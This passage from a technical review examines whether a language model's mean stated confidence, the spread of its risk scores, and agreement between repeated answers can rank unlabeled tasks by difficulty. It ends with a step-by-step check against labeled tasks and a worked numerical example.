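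Asking for an effort rating takes only one more line in the prompt, so it seems worth collecting both confidence and effort. If both rank the same task last, that is somewhat better evidence than either rating alone, although they may share the same biases.

Cho and colleagues ranked tasks by the probability that the model assigned to its preferred option on each question, instead of by stated confidence. They averaged these probabilities within each of seven tasks. The rank correlation between the averages and accuracy was 0.68 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.61 for Qwen3-4B and 0.86 for Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than Qwen3-1.7B and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it ranked the tasks slightly worse. With only seven tasks, two swaps between adjacent tasks in the ranking can account for that difference, so it doesn't show that better calibration harms ranking.

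### Prediction from tables of data

Ren and colleagues tested mean stated confidence on their 31 tables. They asked four models to predict a yes-or-no outcome for up to 1,000 rows per table, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous or whether a diabetic patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. In one prompt, the model chose between two answers, and the researchers read its internal probability for each, calling the probability of the positive answer a risk score. In another prompt, the model gave its best guess and stated the probability that the guess was correct.

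The measure of performance was the AUC (the AUROC of the risk scores), which measures how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones. If 90 percent of patients don't return to the hospital, a model that always answers "no" with 90 percent confidence has 90 percent accuracy and perfect calibration, but its AUC is only 0.5. So high mean confidence can match a model's accuracy and still be a misleading forecast of its AUC.

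Mean stated confidence correlated strongly with AUC for GPT-4o, the strongest model, and much more weakly for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The standard deviation of a model's risk scores was a better signal of AUC for all four. Across the 31 tasks, it explained 60.5 percent of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o and 27.0 percent for Llama. Mean confidence must have explained less, so its correlation with AUC was at most about 0.78 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Llama.

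Spread probably works because these models sometimes give nearly the same prediction for every row, and such predictions can't separate positive from negative cases, however confident they are. The patient example has high mean confidence and no spread, so only the spread would reveal the problem. Spread may have less of an advantage in predicting accuracy on ordinary questions, which have no common positive answer for risk scores to refer to.

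Ren and colleagues tested the spread of risk scores, but not mean stated confidence, on the full set of 316 tasks, which also includes predicting other columns in the same tables. AUC again rose with the spread. For GPT-4o-mini, tasks whose risk scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4 had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks. There were clear exceptions, so they recommend using the spread to choose promising tasks and reject poor ones before testing with labels.

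Two other approaches worked less well. The first was to describe a task to the model and ask how well it would do. GPT-4o's forecasts were somewhat related to its AUC, but less closely than the spread of its risk scores was, and the smaller models' forecasts were unrelated to theirs. The model saw no questions before forecasting, unlike in the answer-free method of Xu and colleagues. The second approach was to predict a model's performance on the main outcome from its performance on other columns of the same table. This worked poorly for all four models, so a good result on one medical task is weak evidence about another task with the same patients.

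Someone with many labeled tasks can train a second model to predict performance from the whole distribution of confidence scores, instead of only the average or spread. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) does this for accuracy, using the sorted confidence scores from each dataset as input. Ren and colleagues predicted AUC from risk scores in the same way, testing on tables left out of training. Their predictions were somewhat tighter than those from spread alone, particularly for Llama. But the distributions that signaled good performance differed between models, so a rule learned from one model may fail on another. The tasks with the highest predicted AUC had risk scores close to 0 or 1 for GPT-4o-mini, but scores spread over a wide range for Llama.

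### Search results and agreement between answers

A similar problem arises on a smaller scale in search, where a system may handle some queries much better than others. In *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a query and 100 passages found by keyword search. The models sorted the passages by relevance and stated their confidence in the quality of the ranking. The test covered 226 queries and three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

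Stated confidence was above 0.8 for most queries, but on average only 35 to 39 percent of the top ten passages were relevant. Stated confidence also ranked the queries poorly by the quality of their results, and the larger models did no better.

Agreement between repeated attempts was a better signal. Guo and colleagues had each model sort the passages 20 more times and measured how much the top ten changed. For the three Qwen models, this agreement had an average rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.45 with the share of relevant passages in the top ten. This signal can fail when a query has many relevant passages, because different runs may put different ones at the top and so disagree even though every result is good.

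Training made stated confidence much more useful. After Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 queries with estimates of its own result quality, its stated number had a rank correlation of 0.82 with quality on similar queries and 0.60 on the original benchmark, where its ECE was still 28 points. A second version, trained to mark each top passage as relevant or not, ranked the benchmark queries slightly less well, with a correlation of 0.57, but forecast their quality more accurately, with an ECE of 18 points.

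For ordinary questions, agreement between repeated answers can also give a task-level signal, much as changes under rewording did in Bao and colleagues' work. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that this agreement followed correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, and that one extra answer per question can be enough when the results are pooled over many questions. A match or mismatch is a very noisy measure for a single question, but the noise averages out across questions. For a task with 200 questions, the share of matching answers has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

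Agreement among a model's answers to the same question doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time. The consistency-based confidence that Yax and colleagues studied has the same limitation. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each of their trivia questions. For four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight, all three extra answers supported the same wrong answer.

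### Checking the ranking on labeled tasks

A user can't measure the slope or task bias on unlabeled tasks, but can estimate both on other tasks with answer keys.

1. Choose labeled tasks that resemble the unlabeled ones in subject, answer format and length. They should range from easy to hard for the model itself. Private questions are better than public benchmarks, since a model may have seen the public answers in training.
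2. Collect answers and confidence with the same model and prompt on every task, labeled and unlabeled, and treat missing replies in the same way.
3. Plot mean confidence against accuracy for the labeled tasks and fit a straight line. Its slope estimates $b$, and the standard deviation of the points around it estimates $\sqrt{u^2+s^2/n}$, the combined effect of bias and sampling error.
4. Compare the mean confidences of the unlabeled tasks with each other. If they vary no more than the labeled points vary around the line, the differences between them could be entirely bias and sampling error.

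It also helps to count the distinct confidence values a model gives, because mean confidence can't rank tasks if the model gives the same value on all of them. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found that stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values in 25 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5-nano used a single value on each of three datasets. But Wang and colleagues found that the same model's mean confidence was 30 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam than on school arithmetic, so the check has to use the prompt and kind of task the user plans to use.

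Suppose a company has six labeled question sets whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points. It fits a line for mean confidence against accuracy and finds a slope of 0.20, with a scatter of 3 points around the line. The standard error of the slope is about 0.07, so mean confidence very probably rises with accuracy. With a slope of 0.15 and a scatter of 5 points, the standard error would be 0.11, and six sets would be too few to show that the slope was positive.

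The company then measures mean confidence on its three unlabeled sets and gets 92 percent for product manuals, 90 for tax law and 82 for chemistry. If it knows nothing else about the sets, the probability that a difference of $\Delta$ points in mean confidence gives the correct order is $\Phi(\Delta/(\sqrt{2}\times 3))$.

| Comparison | Difference in mean confidence | Probability of correct order (%) |
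|---|---|---|
| Manuals easier than tax law | 2 | 68 |
| Tax law easier than chemistry | 8 | 97 |
| Manuals easier than chemistry | 10 | 99 |

These figures are a little too high because six labeled sets give only a rough estimate of the scatter. Correcting for this lowers the 97 percent to about 93 percent. The company can reasonably report that chemistry is the hardest of the three, but it should leave the other two unranked.

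The user shouldn't forecast accuracy from mean confidence here, because a scatter of 3 points divided by a slope of 0.20 gives a standard error of 15 points for each set, even before counting the error in the fitted line. Checking sixteen answers per set would give a smaller error. In general, a forecast from mean confidence is worth reporting only if its error is smaller than that of an estimate from the answers the user could check. Ranking two tasks requires less precision. If their mean confidences differ by at least 1.8 times the scatter, the ranking has about a 90 percent chance of being correct. If the difference is smaller, or the slope might be zero, the user should report neither a forecast nor a ranking and should check answers instead.
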